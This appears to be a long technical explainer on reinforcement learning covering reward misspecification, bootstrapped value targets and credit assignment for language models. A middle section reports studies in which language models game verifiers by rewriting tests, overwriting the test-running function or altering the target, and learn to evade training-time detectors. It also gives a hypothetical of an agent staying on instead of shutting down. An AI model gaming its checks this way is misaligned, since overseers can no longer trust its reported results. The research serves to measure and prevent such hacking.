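Every unpenalised agent ended up worse than the base policy. Both penalties prevented the collapse, but in the pandemic and glucose simulators, agents trained with the KL penalty did essentially no better than the base policy. For the chatbot, the two ways of counting are equivalent because each episode is a single response, so the penalties differ only in which divergence they use. The chatbot's "true" reward was a larger learned reward model, which is itself a proxy for human judgement.

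These figures use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, which a designer cannot see outside a test environment. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the χ² penalty on visits worked over a wider range of strengths, so a bad guess does less harm. Their theorem does not guarantee that an improvement exists.

### Paying for a means to the goal

A designer who knows the goal exactly can still write a hackable reward by also rewarding a step towards that goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small reward for the step can ruin the result.

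The example has three states. The true reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the middle state and a large number M in the goal state. In the common and middle states, the agent can stay or move. A move from the common state succeeds with only a small probability ε. A move from the middle state always reaches the goal state, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step, which the agent achieves by moving whenever it can.

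With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a round trip lasts 102 steps on average, with 100 of them in the common state and one in each of the others. Its true reward is 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step. If the proxy gives a reward of 5 in the middle state, perhaps to encourage the agent along the way, the round trip earns 105 in proxy reward, or 1.03 per step, but staying in the middle state earns 5 per step. The best policy for the proxy is therefore to go to the middle state and stay there, which gives a true reward of −1 on every step, the lowest average possible in this environment.

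Any proxy reward above 0.99 in the middle state has the same effect, even though 0.99 is only about 1% of the reward at the goal. This is because the agent can be in the middle state on every step but at the goal on only one step in 102.

Marklund and colleagues call the underlying mistake a conflation of reward and value. The middle state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal comes next. A proxy conflates the two if, apart from a positive scaling and an added constant, it equals

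(1 − β) × reward + β × value

for some β above 0 and no greater than 1. They call β the degree of conflation. The example has no discount factor, so value here means the total reward an optimal agent will collect from a state, counted relative to the long-run average. The table sets the value of the common state to zero.

| Number paid in each state | Common | Middle | Goal | Average when moving on | Average when staying in the middle |
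|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 5 | 100 | 1.03 | 5 |
| Value paid as reward | 0 | 97.06 | 99.03 | 1.92 | 97.06 |

The proxy in the second row has a β of about 6%. With these values of M and ε, any β above about 2% traps the agent.

In their main theorem, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that for any fixed degree of conflation β, however slight, every optimal policy for the proxy earns −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof, given in an extended version of the paper, works when ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For a β of 10%, that means an ε below 0.033 and an M above 900. These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary, as the earlier numbers show.

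#### Where this is dangerous

Slight conflation is harmful when an environment has some high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and some high-value states that it can visit as often as it likes but whose reward is well below average. The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely, though they say their exact definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real learned rewards.

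In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained Atari agents on reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder to fetch a key. Finishing the level ends the game, so the agent can earn that reward only once, but it can stand on the top rung indefinitely. The learned reward was high there, and the trained agent stayed on the ladder.

They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. The therapist first asks the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. If the learned reward function rewards each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the best policy under that function is to repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. An agent whose intended objective is to shut down could fail in the same way, by staying on to collect reward for steps towards shutting down.

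#### Why shaping avoids the trap

Potential-based shaping also adds reward based on a state's estimated value, but subtracts it when the agent leaves the state. Suppose the designer keeps the true reward and uses the values in the table as the potential. Without discounting, shaping adds 97.06 − 97.06 = 0 when the agent stays in the middle state, so the agent gets only the true reward of −1. Shaping also adds zero over a full round trip, so the agent still earns 0.97 per step.

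### Learning value as if it were reward

Designers rarely set out to reward value directly, but they can end up doing so when they learn the reward from human choices. In a standard method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, people compare two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one. The designer then fits a reward model, usually a neural network, on the assumption that the probability of choosing a clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on rewards of this kind.

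People also care about what a clip will lead to. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to be healthy. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a model in which a person judges a clip by the rewards in it plus the expected value of the state where it ends. The person's choice then reflects beliefs about the future as well as goals.

Suppose two one-step clips start in the common state, and one ends in the middle state while the other ends in the common state. The reward of the shared starting state cancels, so the person compares values of 97.06 and 0 and prefers the first clip. The reward model has no term for the future, so it can fit this choice only by giving the middle state a reward 97.06 higher than the common state's.

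Marklund and colleagues prove that, in general, unlimited comparisons of one-step clips that link all the states produce a learned reward equal to value plus a constant. This is complete conflation, the last row of the table, and in their example it traps the agent whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. Longer clips contain more of the actual reward, so the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value. This reduces the degree of conflation, but a small degree can be enough to trap the agent.

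The assumption of unlimited data matters here because, under the logistic formula that both models of choice use, a gap of 97 makes the choice so nearly certain that no real dataset could measure the gap. A practical reward model would learn only that the gap is large, which would help little in an environment where a gap of 1 is enough.

The outcome also depends on how people judge. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) assumes that they judge by regret, or how far each action falls short of the best one. The same fitting procedure then learns the optimal advantage, Q − V, for each action. In the corridor, this is the last column of the table of shaping rewards, so the best policy stays the same. However, Marklund and colleagues note that agents in that work did poorly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

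Neither assumption has to hold exactly for people in general, but a designer who interprets choices as evidence of immediate reward is making an assumption that contradicts both models.

### Reward hacking in language models

Developers often train language models on programming and mathematics problems and have a program check the answers. This check is also a proxy. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment where researchers can measure the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward exactly. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and has to combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target. It can edit both the problem file and the test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which Khalifa and colleagues never used in training, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem.

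Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzle. They then trained models that had not cheated to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, which is common practice, but about 1.2% of those had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning but reached cheating rates above 96% in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

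Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also learned a particular way to cheat from the examples. It cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number to one it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues then held the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that showed cheating from 5% to 20%. All three small models they tested began cheating earlier when the share was higher. This makes it fairly clear that the cheating examples were the cause, so filtering examples by the proxy reward can pass cheating on to the next model.

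Models can also find a loophole without any such examples. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B solved programming problems in an environment where its code could replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt named the function but did not mention that it could be replaced. Before training, the model replaced the function or tried to in 0.09% of answers. In every run, it found the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, it passed 79% of evaluation problems by cheating, and on another 14% it gave a correct answer but still replaced the function.

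Other attempts to produce reward hacking have been less successful. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. GPT-OSS models generalised hacking much more readily after fine-tuning on examples. How soon a model hacks evidently depends on the model, its earlier training and how easy the loophole is to find, so the rate in one test environment is a poor guide to the rate in another.

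### What the remedies achieved

#### Better rewards

Removing the loophole works when the designer knows about it. In *Steering RL Training*, the same model trained without the faulty test function cheated about 0% of the time. Finding every loophole in a large collection of tasks is difficult. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes a recent language model, reports that its coding agents could pass tests by recovering solutions left behind when the environment was built, or by fetching them over the network. The developers cleaned the environments and then screened them adversarially, which revealed many exploits that neither training nor the cleanup had exposed.

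A reward can also be corrected after it has been designed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that its repaired reward is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, meaning that an agent that maximises it does at least as well as the base policy on the true reward. This guarantee is much weaker than unhackability in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

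#### Limits on how the policy changes

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found in experiments on small Qwen language models that the usual KL penalty worked reasonably well at limiting reward hacking, but a penalty on the gradient of the reward did better in most cases. The gradient penalty favours policies whose reward is not sensitive to small changes in the network. Its advantage was clearest with weak reward models. With the strongest reward model, where there was less hacking to prevent, another method slightly beat it.

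Limits of this kind don't control the direction in which a policy moves. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that a penalty for leaving the original policy bounds only how far the policy moves, so a short move towards cheating is penalised no more than an equally short move towards better answers. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict each update to directions taken from clean training. On mathematics problems, this preserved more of the model's performance and delayed the hacking but did not prevent it.

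#### Detection during training

A detector can flag suspected hacks so that training penalises them or leaves them out. With a perfect detector, *Steering RL Training* reduced hacking to about 0% by penalising flagged answers and to 0.9% by leaving them out. Some hacking remained with the second method because it did not exclude correct answers in which the model had also replaced the test function, and the model did this increasingly often. Both methods produced models that solved more problems than the model trained without the loophole, which the researchers could not explain.

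When the researchers made the perfect detector wrong 10% of the time, one of three training runs still learned the hack despite the penalties, and the hacking rate averaged 15%. Less accurate detectors also hurt coding performance more because they penalised honest answers. However, a detector's overall accuracy did not reliably indicate how well penalties based on it would prevent hacking. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations was only 80% accurate during training, yet penalties based on it eliminated hacking. This may be because it also detected early signs of the behaviour, though the researchers did not confirm this.

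*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also uses a shortcut detector's score in the training signal, for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It reports that the models did much less reward hacking and recovered their coding performance.

Training a model against a detector makes the detector part of the reward, so the model can hack it too. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that models learned to evade even highly accurate detectors by exploiting their systematic errors. Detectors that gave the model more to learn from were better at suppressing hacking, but models also evaded them more often. Redesigned detectors did well in two other settings, medical chat and biography writing, at best cutting hacking from 70–100% to zero. To measure these effects, the researchers needed a separate check that the model had never trained against.

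## What a bootstrapped target makes the agent learn

Even with a correct reward, what an agent learns depends on the target its value estimates move towards. The target determines which policy the estimates describe, and some targets make the estimates grow without limit in tasks where every reward is zero.

### Five targets for one move

Suppose an agent in the corridor chooses left or right by coin flip. From cell 1 it moves right, left, right, and right again through the exit, so its rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 10. Suppose its estimates are correct for the coin-flip policy, at 5.24 for cell 1 and 7.36 for cell 2. The table shows the target that each of five common methods computes for the first move. Here s₁ and s₂ are the states after one and two moves, and a₁ is the agent's action in s₁.

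| Method | Target | Number here | Policy whose value it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … to the end | 7.3 | The policy that chose the moves |
| One-step | r₁ + γV(s₁) | 6.6 | The policy that chose the moves |
| n-step, with n = 2 | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s₂) | 4.2 | The policy that chose the moves |
| SARSA | r₁ + γQ(s₁, a₁) | 4.2 | The policy that chose the moves |
| Q-learning | r₁ + γ max Q(s₁, ·) | 9.0 | The best policy |

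The Monte Carlo target is the full return. It contains no estimates, so the critic's errors cannot affect it, but it depends on every later random event and varies a lot between episodes. The one-step target depends on a single move and uses the critic's estimate for everything after it. An n-step target uses n real rewards and then an estimate. SARSA, named for the state, action, reward, state and action used in each update, applies the one-step idea to Q values.

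Over many episodes the first four targets all average 6.6, the value of moving right from cell 1 and choosing every later move by coin flip. The Q-learning target is 9 because it uses the highest Q value in cell 2, whatever the agent does there. More data will not remove this difference, because 6.6 and 9 are the correct values for two different policies.

Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning that it learns about one policy from the behaviour of another. SARSA is on-policy, so it learns about the policy it is following. A standard test of the difference is a grid with the start and the goal in the two bottom corners and a cliff between them. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent takes a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, where random actions sometimes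 send the agent over. SARSA's targets include the penalties for those falls, so it learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training.

If the random actions gradually stop, both methods end up on the shortest path. Until then, the better choice depends on whether the agent will still act at random in use. The choice also matters when people interrupt an agent during training.

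### Why repeated updates settle on one answer

A bootstrapped target contains a guess, so it isn't obvious that learning from it leads anywhere. The standard argument uses the Bellman operator, which takes a whole table of Q values and replaces every entry with its expected one-step target:

new Q(s, a) = expected r + γ × expected max Q(s′, ·)

Take any two tables, U and W, and let D be the largest difference between them in any entry.

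1. In any state, the highest value in U exceeds the highest value in W by at most D. If b is the best action in U, then W's entry for b is at most D lower, and W's highest entry is at least as large as that. The same holds with U and W exchanged.
2. Averaging over the possible next states cannot produce a difference larger than D.
3. The expected reward is the same in both new tables, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other.
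4. What remains carries a factor of γ. The new tables therefore differ by at most γD in any entry.

An operator that always shrinks differences in this way is a contraction. If we apply it repeatedly to one table, the largest change in each pass is at most γ times the largest change in the pass before. With γ below 1, the changes shrink toward zero and the table approaches a fixed point, which is a table that another pass leaves unchanged. There can be only one fixed point, because two that differed by D would have to satisfy D ≤ γD, which requires D to be zero.

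In the corridor, a table that starts at zero reaches the correct Q values in four passes, while one that starts at 100 in every entry takes 25. We get the operator for a given policy by averaging over that policy's actions instead of taking the maximum. The same steps show that this operator's only fixed point is the policy's value function.

In practice, the agent updates one table entry at a time, using one observed step. This tabular form of Q-learning still converges to the fixed point if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace.

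Adamczyk and colleagues used the same steps in their convergence proof for shaping with the agent's own value estimates. The shaping reward subtracts η times the current state's value, which can also differ between two tables. The shrinking factor therefore rises from γ to |η| + γ|1 + η|, and the proof holds only if this factor stays below 1. The condition is sufficient but evidently not necessary, because in a 7 × 7 grid convergence was fastest with η at about three times the proven limit, which cut the number of passes by roughly 20%.

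### What the values are consistent with

At the fixed point, the value function is Bellman consistent and the updates average to zero. The values are then correct for the reward, discount factor and policy used in the target, which may not be the ones the designer intended.

The corridor has many consistent value functions. For the policy that always moves right, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 changes the values of cells 0, 1 and 2 from 8.1, 9 and 10 to 2.5, 5 and 10. The coin-flip policy gives a third set of values. All three sets have an average TD error of zero. The value function of the agent that leaves the parcel behind also has an average TD error of zero, as long as the reward ignores the parcel. A designer who sees TD errors near zero in a training log therefore cannot tell whether the target matches the intended objective. If the designer then corrects the reward, the agent has to relearn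 its values, starting from the old ones.

Consistency also depends on the data. Suppose there are eight recorded episodes and rewards are not discounted. One episode starts in state A, moves to state B with reward 0, and ends with reward 0. The other seven start in B; six end with reward 1 and one ends with reward 0. Monte Carlo and one-step learning both estimate the value of B as 6/8, or 0.75. For A, Monte Carlo gives 0, the only return observed from A. One-step learning, repeated on the same eight episodes until its estimates stop changing, gives 0.75, because A always led to B.

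The one-step answer is the exact value for the process that best fits the records, and it should predict new episodes better if B is the same situation however the agent got there. If the state description leaves something out, the one-step answer can predict worse than the full returns. Suppose the agent in the corridor gets a reward of 10 only for delivering the parcel, and its input shows whether it is carrying the parcel in cell 1 but not in cell 2. If it carries the parcel half the time, cell 2 gets a value of 5. The one-step target for cell 1 is then 4.5 with or without the parcel, whereas the full returns are 9 with it and 0 without it, so bootstrapping through cell 2 erases a difference that the designer cares about.

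### Updates that never settle

The contraction proof assumes that each value estimate can be changed independently. A neural network usually has far fewer parameters than the task has states, so correcting one estimate changes others.

Suppose two states share a single parameter w, with an estimate of w for the first state and 2w for the second. The only move from the first state leads to the second, and every reward is zero. Both true values are zero, which the estimates match exactly when w is zero. The TD error for the move is γ × 2w − w, so an update with learning rate α gives

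new w = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] × w

If γ exceeds 0.5, the multiplier is above 1 and each update moves w further from zero. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, w grows by 8% per update, so a starting value of 10 reaches about 22,000 after 100 updates. It grows because raising the first estimate also raises its target, by 1.8 times as much. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

The growth also depends on never updating the second state. Suppose its only move ends the episode with reward 0. Its estimate is then too high by 2w, and since the estimate changes by twice as much as w, an update lowers w by 4αw. Updating both states at once multiplies w by 1 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 4) = 0.68, so w shrinks quickly. An on-policy learner makes both updates, because an agent that enters the second state also has to leave it. An off-policy learner may not make the second update, for instance if the recorded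 behaviour never includes the action that the learned policy would take there.

Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. In this example, removing any one of the three prevents divergence. A table would give each state its own entry, and a Monte Carlo target for the first state would be the actual return, zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DQN has all three, since it uses a neural network, bootstraps, and learns about the greedy policy while sometimes acting at random.

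In 1995, Baird gave an example in which learning from a bootstrapped target makes the weights of a linear estimate (a weighted sum of fixed features) grow without limit. The example has seven states and zero reward everywhere, and the estimate can represent the true values exactly. The weights grow even when the updates use exact averages instead of samples. Updating the states in proportion to how often the learned policy visits them restores convergence.

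For on-policy learning with linear estimates there is a guarantee. If γ is below 1, the policy stays fixed and the learning rate falls suitably, then one-step learning converges, and in a task that never ends its error obeys

one-step error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × smallest possible error

The error is the squared difference between the estimated values and the policy's true values, averaged over states weighted by how often the policy visits them. Monte Carlo learning reaches the smallest possible error. One-step learning often learns faster in practice, but its error can be up to 10 times as large when γ is 0.9 and up to 100 times as large when γ is 0.99.

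The bound does not cover Q-learning or neural networks in general. It also concerns average error, and an agent with a small average error can still rank the wrong action first in a state where two actions have nearly equal values.

### Holding the target still

DQN computes its targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways to refresh this copy. DQN replaces it at intervals, while many actor-critic methods move it a small fraction of the way towards the current network at every step.

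In the example above, w still grows when the targets come from a frozen copy. With w at 10, the frozen target for the first state is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and training moves w to 18. The next copy gives a target of 32.4. Adding updates for the second state may not stop the growth. Suppose the agent stays in the second state with probability 0.99 on each step, and otherwise the episode ends. If each round fits w as closely as possible to both frozen targets, weighting the two states equally, then w is multiplied by 1.19γ per round and grows whenever γ is above 0.84. The agent spends about 100 steps in the second state for each step in the first, and weighting the fit in that proportion makes w shrink.

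*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that target networks stabilise the updates without changing their fixed point. That fixed point is the true value function only under further conditions, such as the network being able to represent it, and these may not hold for neural networks trained on off-policy data. Existing proofs are similarly limited. According to *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, one analysis of periodic copying applies only to tabular Q-learning, and another proves convergence for linear Q-learning but adds regularisation that changes the solution.

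An old copy also gives out-of-date targets. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between stability and recency, and proposes prioritizing updates on which the current network and the copy agree. Agreement makes a stale target less likely, but it isn't evidence that the target is correct. In the two-state example, the targets from both networks would initially push w up.

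In a lecture at the University of Wisconsin, Hanna stressed that each part of the deadly triad is a matter of degree in deep reinforcement learning. Longer n-step returns reduce the weight on estimates, larger networks reduce unwanted generalisation between states, and the choice of replay buffer samples affects how far the data differs from what the current policy would produce. This helps explain why DQN often works despite having all three parts. It also means designers usually learn whether a particular system is stable by running it.

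The critic's targets also move when the policy that picks actions inside them changes. TD3+BC, a method for learning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, uses one policy both to act and to pick the next action in the critic's target, so any change meant to improve how the agent acts also moves the targets. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) uses a separate policy for each job. Training adjusts how closely each policy has to follow the recorded behaviour. For the policy inside the target, this adjustment penalises updates that change the target values.

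On 15 simulated control tasks, with four training runs each, the average normalised score rose from 61.2 to 83.0. Most of the improvement was in the six maze tasks, where the average went from 31.7 to 70.0. Steadier targets probably account for only part of the improvement. Two versions kept both policies but used simpler rules to adjust the acting policy, and they scored 78.8 and 79.4. When Cho and colleagues adjusted only the acting policy in IQL, whose targets never depended on that policy, the average still rose from 69.3 to 73.5.

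### Targets that widen the gap between actions

An agent needs correct values mainly to rank its actions. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action in a state and the next best. In cell 0 of the corridor, the gap is 8.1 − 7.29 = 0.81, so opposite errors of about 0.4 in the two estimates could reverse the agent's choice.

In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) changed the target to make such gaps larger. In their example, an agent with an endless supply of cake can eat or abstain. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and leaves the state unchanged. Eating gives a reward of 1, but half the time it leads to a bad state from which the agent never returns. With γ = 0.9, suppose the bad state is worth −2.44. Eating once and then abstaining forever is worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 2.44, or about −0.1. This is the optimal Q value of eating, because it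 assumes the agent makes the best choice at every later step, which here is to abstain.

An agent that overestimates the value of eating by slightly more than 0.1 will eat every time it is in that state, not just once, and this policy is worth −0.18. The ordinary Q value therefore understates the loss from the mistake the agent would actually make.

Their consistent Bellman operator changes the target only when an action leaves the agent in the same state. The target then uses that action's Q value instead of the highest one, as if the agent would repeat the action. ("Consistent" refers to this repetition, not to Bellman consistency.) The value of eating becomes −0.18, and the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.18. The effect is larger in the corridor, where moving left in cell 0 leaves the agent in place. The new value of that move satisfies Q = 0 + 0.9Q, so it is zero. The gap in cell 0 rises from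 0.81 to 8.1, and moving right is still the best action.

#### How far a target can move

Bellemare and colleagues call an operator optimality-preserving if repeated use brings the highest value in each state to its ordinary optimal value and leaves every suboptimal action below it. An operator is gap-increasing if it leaves every action gap at least as large as the ordinary operator would. They proved that a changed target has both properties if it meets two conditions at every step, for some fixed α from 0 up to but not including 1:

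- new target ≤ ordinary target
- new target ≥ ordinary target − α × [highest current Q in the state − current Q of the action]

The second condition limits how much a designer may subtract from an action's target to a fraction of its shortfall, which is the gap between its estimated value and that of the action that currently looks best. The action that currently looks best has no shortfall, so its target must stay the same. The optimal action may look worse than another for a while, and may then lose value. But it loses only a fraction of its shortfall, and the wrong action keeps its ordinary target, so the optimal action eventually overtakes it.

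The proof holds even if the new operator is not a contraction and the estimates for suboptimal actions never converge. But it requires the Q values to be represented exactly, so it gives no guarantee for a neural network. Bellemare and colleagues also showed that an operator that raises a target above the ordinary one, or subtracts more than the whole bracket, can lead to wrong values even in a task with a single state. They left open what happens when α is exactly 1.

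Subtracting the full amount that the second condition allows gives a form of advantage learning, which Baird proposed in 1999. It divides every action gap by 1 − α, so α = 0.5 doubles the gaps. Lu and Squillante (2018), in *A Family of Robust Stochastic Operators for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a fixed rule can fail to preserve the best action if it widens gaps too far, and they propose randomised operators instead. *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) built advantage learning into the operator for a given policy and evaluated the result by the same two properties.

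#### The bicycle again

Bellemare and colleagues tested the consistent operator on Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle. A one-kilometre ride takes at least 50,000 steps, so a single action changes very little and the gaps between action values are small. They stored values at ten points along each of six dimensions and interpolated between them. Early in the computation, the ordinary operator produced policies that circled the goal forever, while the consistent operator soon produced policies that reached it. Randløv and Alstrøm's agent had circled because of a faulty reward. Here both operators were given the same task, so the difference came from the value estimates.

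They also trained DQN with the advantage learning update rule on 60 Atari games, with ten runs per game. This version scored significantly higher than ordinary DQN on 37 games and lower on one. The median improvement was 8.4% and the mean 27%, so a minority of games accounts for much of the gain. They chose α using only five of the 60 games, so that choice is unlikely to have inflated the overall results much.

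In the game *Space Invaders*, the new rules also gave lower and more realistic value estimates. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates biases targets upward. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the higher estimate averages +0.5. This bias is worst when the action values are close together, so Bellemare and colleagues suggest that wider gaps between them reduce it, though they did not test this directly. Double Q-learning addresses the same bias by using one set of estimates to pick the action and another to value it.

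### The same guess in the reward and in the target

A designer who has a guess Φ about the value of a state can use it as a starting value, as a potential in the reward, or as a replacement for the agent's own estimate in the target. Suppose cell 0 also has a door to a side cell, where the agent can only stay and every reward is zero. The designer wrongly guesses that this cell is worth 10 and makes no guess about the others. The table compares the effects of the three uses.

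| Where the guess goes | First target for entering the side cell | Value of entering after long experience |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value of the estimate | 9 | 0 |
| Reward, as a potential | 9 | 0 |
| Target, in place of the estimate | 9 | 9 |

All three make the side cell attractive at first, because 0.9 × 10 = 9 is more than the 8.1 for walking to the exit. A starting value then falls as the agent stays in the cell and receives no reward. Potential-based shaping adds 9 to the reward on entry, but each later step in the cell adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Discounted to the time of entry, these penalties sum to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, which cancels the 9 added on entry.

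With the replaced target, r + γΦ, the agent can stay in the side cell for a million steps without changing anything. None of that experience enters the target for the door, which stays at 9, and a perfectly trained agent goes through the door every time. The replacement also breaks the first of Bellemare and colleagues' conditions, since the target is above the ordinary one as soon as the agent's own estimate for the side cell falls below 10. (The compensated targets in a later section also alter the target, but with a correction computed from value estimates.)

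Replacing the estimate helps when the guess is good. The target no longer moves, so learning Q values becomes an ordinary prediction problem, and the feedback that made w grow disappears. If the guess for every state is within δ of the optimal value, each Q value ends up within γδ of its correct value, and the agent chooses correctly wherever the action gap exceeds 2γδ. The smallest gap in the original corridor is 0.81, so a guess that is off by less than 0.45 in every state would give the right policy.

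#### An experiment that tried both

In *Perceptual Values from Observation*, Edwards and Isbell (2019) learned to estimate value from demonstrations that showed neither actions nor rewards. They assumed that each demonstration ended at the goal, so they gave its last frame a value of 1 and a frame k steps earlier a value of γᵏ. They then trained a neural network to predict these values from images. When trained on ten videos of people pouring liquid, the network predicted higher values as the glass filled in a new video.

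Edwards and Isbell then replaced the bootstrapped part of the Q-learning target with the network's predicted value of the next state in one version, and used the predictions as a potential for shaping in another. They warned that the replacement might be too strong a signal where the predictions were wrong, which could leave the agent stuck in a poor area.

Edwards and Isbell trained the network on 1,000 episodes from an expert agent in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin. They tested both versions, replacing the bootstrapped value and shaping, on easy levels that the network had not seen. Over five runs, both learned significantly faster than ordinary reinforcement learning. Edwards and Isbell suggest that shaping also did well because replacing the bootstrapped value essentially initialises the Q values, and Wiewiora had proved that initialising Q values is equivalent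 to shaping.

That explanation fits early training, when a guess has the same effect in all three rows of the table. It does not fit the end of training, because the effect of a starting value fades while a replaced target continues to affect what the agent learns. The results cannot distinguish these cases, since the predictions were apparently good enough on these levels. A harder test would include places like the side cell, where the network has to extrapolate because experts never go there.

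For the shaping version, Edwards and Isbell write the reward as γV(next state) − V(current state), with no separate reward for the coin. If the agent trained on that alone, its only incentive to reach the coin would be the potential left over in the final state. Grześ identified this leftover potential as a fault. Setting it to zero, as his rule requires, would give every policy the same return.

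## Assigning credit when training language models

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. A program then checks the finished answer and gives one reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

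An agent that uses tools works in larger units called turns. In each turn, the model writes a command, a program runs it, and the model receives the result. The reward again comes at the end, when the model declares the task complete or reaches the turn limit.

Training has to turn this one reward into a signal for every token or turn, a problem known as credit assignment. The number of actions makes this hard. Clay and colleagues note that a conversation of several turns can involve more than 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in earlier well-known successes of reinforcement learning.

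The signal for each action is its advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. The policy learns from the advantage in the same way that the actor in the corridor learned from the TD error.

### A learned critic

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind most early RLHF, gets its expectations from a critic. It usually combines the critic's estimates by generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

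Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δₜ is the TD error at step t, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight given to later TD errors. At λ = 0, the advantage is δₜ alone. At λ = 1, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel, which leaves the actual return minus V(sₜ), the critic's estimate before the step.

Suppose a model solves a problem in four steps and gets a reward of 1 for the correct answer, with γ = 1. The critic estimates the chance of success before each step as 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6.

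| Step | Critic's estimate before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.13 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.15 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The critic's estimate fell after step 2, so with a low λ, training discourages that step even though the answer was correct. This is the detailed feedback the designer wants if the critic is right, but it penalizes a good step if the critic is wrong.

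A low λ therefore favours whatever the critic overrates. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.1 too high whenever the model has just restated the problem. At λ = 0, restating the problem gets 0.1 too much credit, and the next step gets too little because the estimate returns to normal. At λ = 1, the error cancels out of the credit for restating. The critic still supplies V(sₜ), but this value doesn't depend on which token the model chooses next, so an error in it adds noise without favouring any choice on average.

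The choice of λ matters more for long answers, because the final reward reaches a token n steps earlier with a weight of λⁿ when γ is 1. With λ = 0.95 and 1,000 tokens to go, that weight is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so updates to the first tokens depend almost entirely on the critic. Some recent methods therefore move λ closer to 1 as answers get longer. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) uses λ = 0.999888 for answers of up to 8,192 tokens, which gives the final reward a weight of about 40% at the first token of the longest answers. On a set of reasoning puzzles, this setting earned significantly more reward than λ = 1, so relying a little on the critic can be worth the bias it adds.

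### A group average instead of a critic

A critic is expensive. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that it is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it roughly doubles the memory needed, and any drift in its predictions passes into the advantages. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without one. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward R with the group's average:

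A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

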